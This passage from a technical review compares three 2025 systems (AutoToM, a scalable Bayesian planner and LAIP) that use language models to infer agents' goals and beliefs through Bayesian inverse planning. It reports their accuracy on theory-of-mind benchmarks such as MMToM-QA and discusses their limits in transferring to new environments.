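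Three systems from 2025 replace the planner with a language model as well. The language model estimates how likely an action is for someone with a given goal and belief, and ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process than the other two. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) presents a "scalable Bayesian planner". *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents a system called LAIP. The table shows where each part of the calculation comes from.

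| System | Which variables to include | Possible goals and beliefs | Probability of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | Researchers | Test question | Language model |
| LAIP | Researchers | Language model | Language model |

**AutoToM** starts with as few variables as possible and adds more if its answer is too uncertain. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM first considers only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes, which gives a probability of 0.50. It then adds her action and her goal, since arranging the roses suggests that she thinks they are fresh. It can also take earlier events into account. To choose between models, it uses the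 score

−(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

where α sets the penalty for complexity. This score favors confident answers whether or not they are correct, so it could select a model that is confidently wrong.

AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time on five sets of questions about mental states, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used, when GPT-4o answered directly. Letting researchers choose the variables raised AutoToM's accuracy only to 82.7%. Much of the computation now comes from calls to the language model. AutoToM reduces it by discarding unlikely hypotheses early. Without this step, it used 53% more text and was about as accurate.

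**The scalable Bayesian planner** uses Llama 3.1 405B, a language model too large to retrain cheaply. The researchers instead trained a model with 8 billion parameters on simulated household behavior and used it to adjust the large model's probabilities:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

If training doubles the probability that the small model gives to opening a cabinet, the large model's probability for that action also doubles before rescaling.

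They tested this on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about what people searching for objects in an apartment believe or want. Accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 69.4% without the adjustment and 93.0% for people. When they moved the scenes to settings such as ancient Egypt and outer space, accuracy stayed between 79.7% and 80.5%. This is a kind of transfer, but the questions were still about beliefs and goals.

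One test of LAIP, much like the story of the student and the food trucks, was to infer an agent's food preferences. The agent walks toward a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. LAIP gave a probability of 0.48 to the correct explanation, that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave it only 0.01 when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for that explanation fell to 0.003. Over ten paths, LAIP's answers with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. A language model can therefore approximate a planner's probabilities well in a world with a few rooms. On the 300 questions about goals in MMToM-QA, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, while GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%.

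GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so these gains over direct prompting may be smaller with current models. None of the three papers tests whether a system can watch an agent in one environment and predict its actions in another. The closest test is by Jha and colleagues, in which AutoToM, using small language models, predicted actions less accurately than ROTE. ROTE's programs also run quickly once a language model has written them.

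How well these systems would transfer probably depends on what has changed. A language model can predict that, in almost any kitchen, someone who wants milk will usually open the refrigerator. Predicting which way that person will walk when a doorway is blocked requires comparing the lengths of the remaining routes. A* search can compute these lengths exactly, but a language model can only estimate them.
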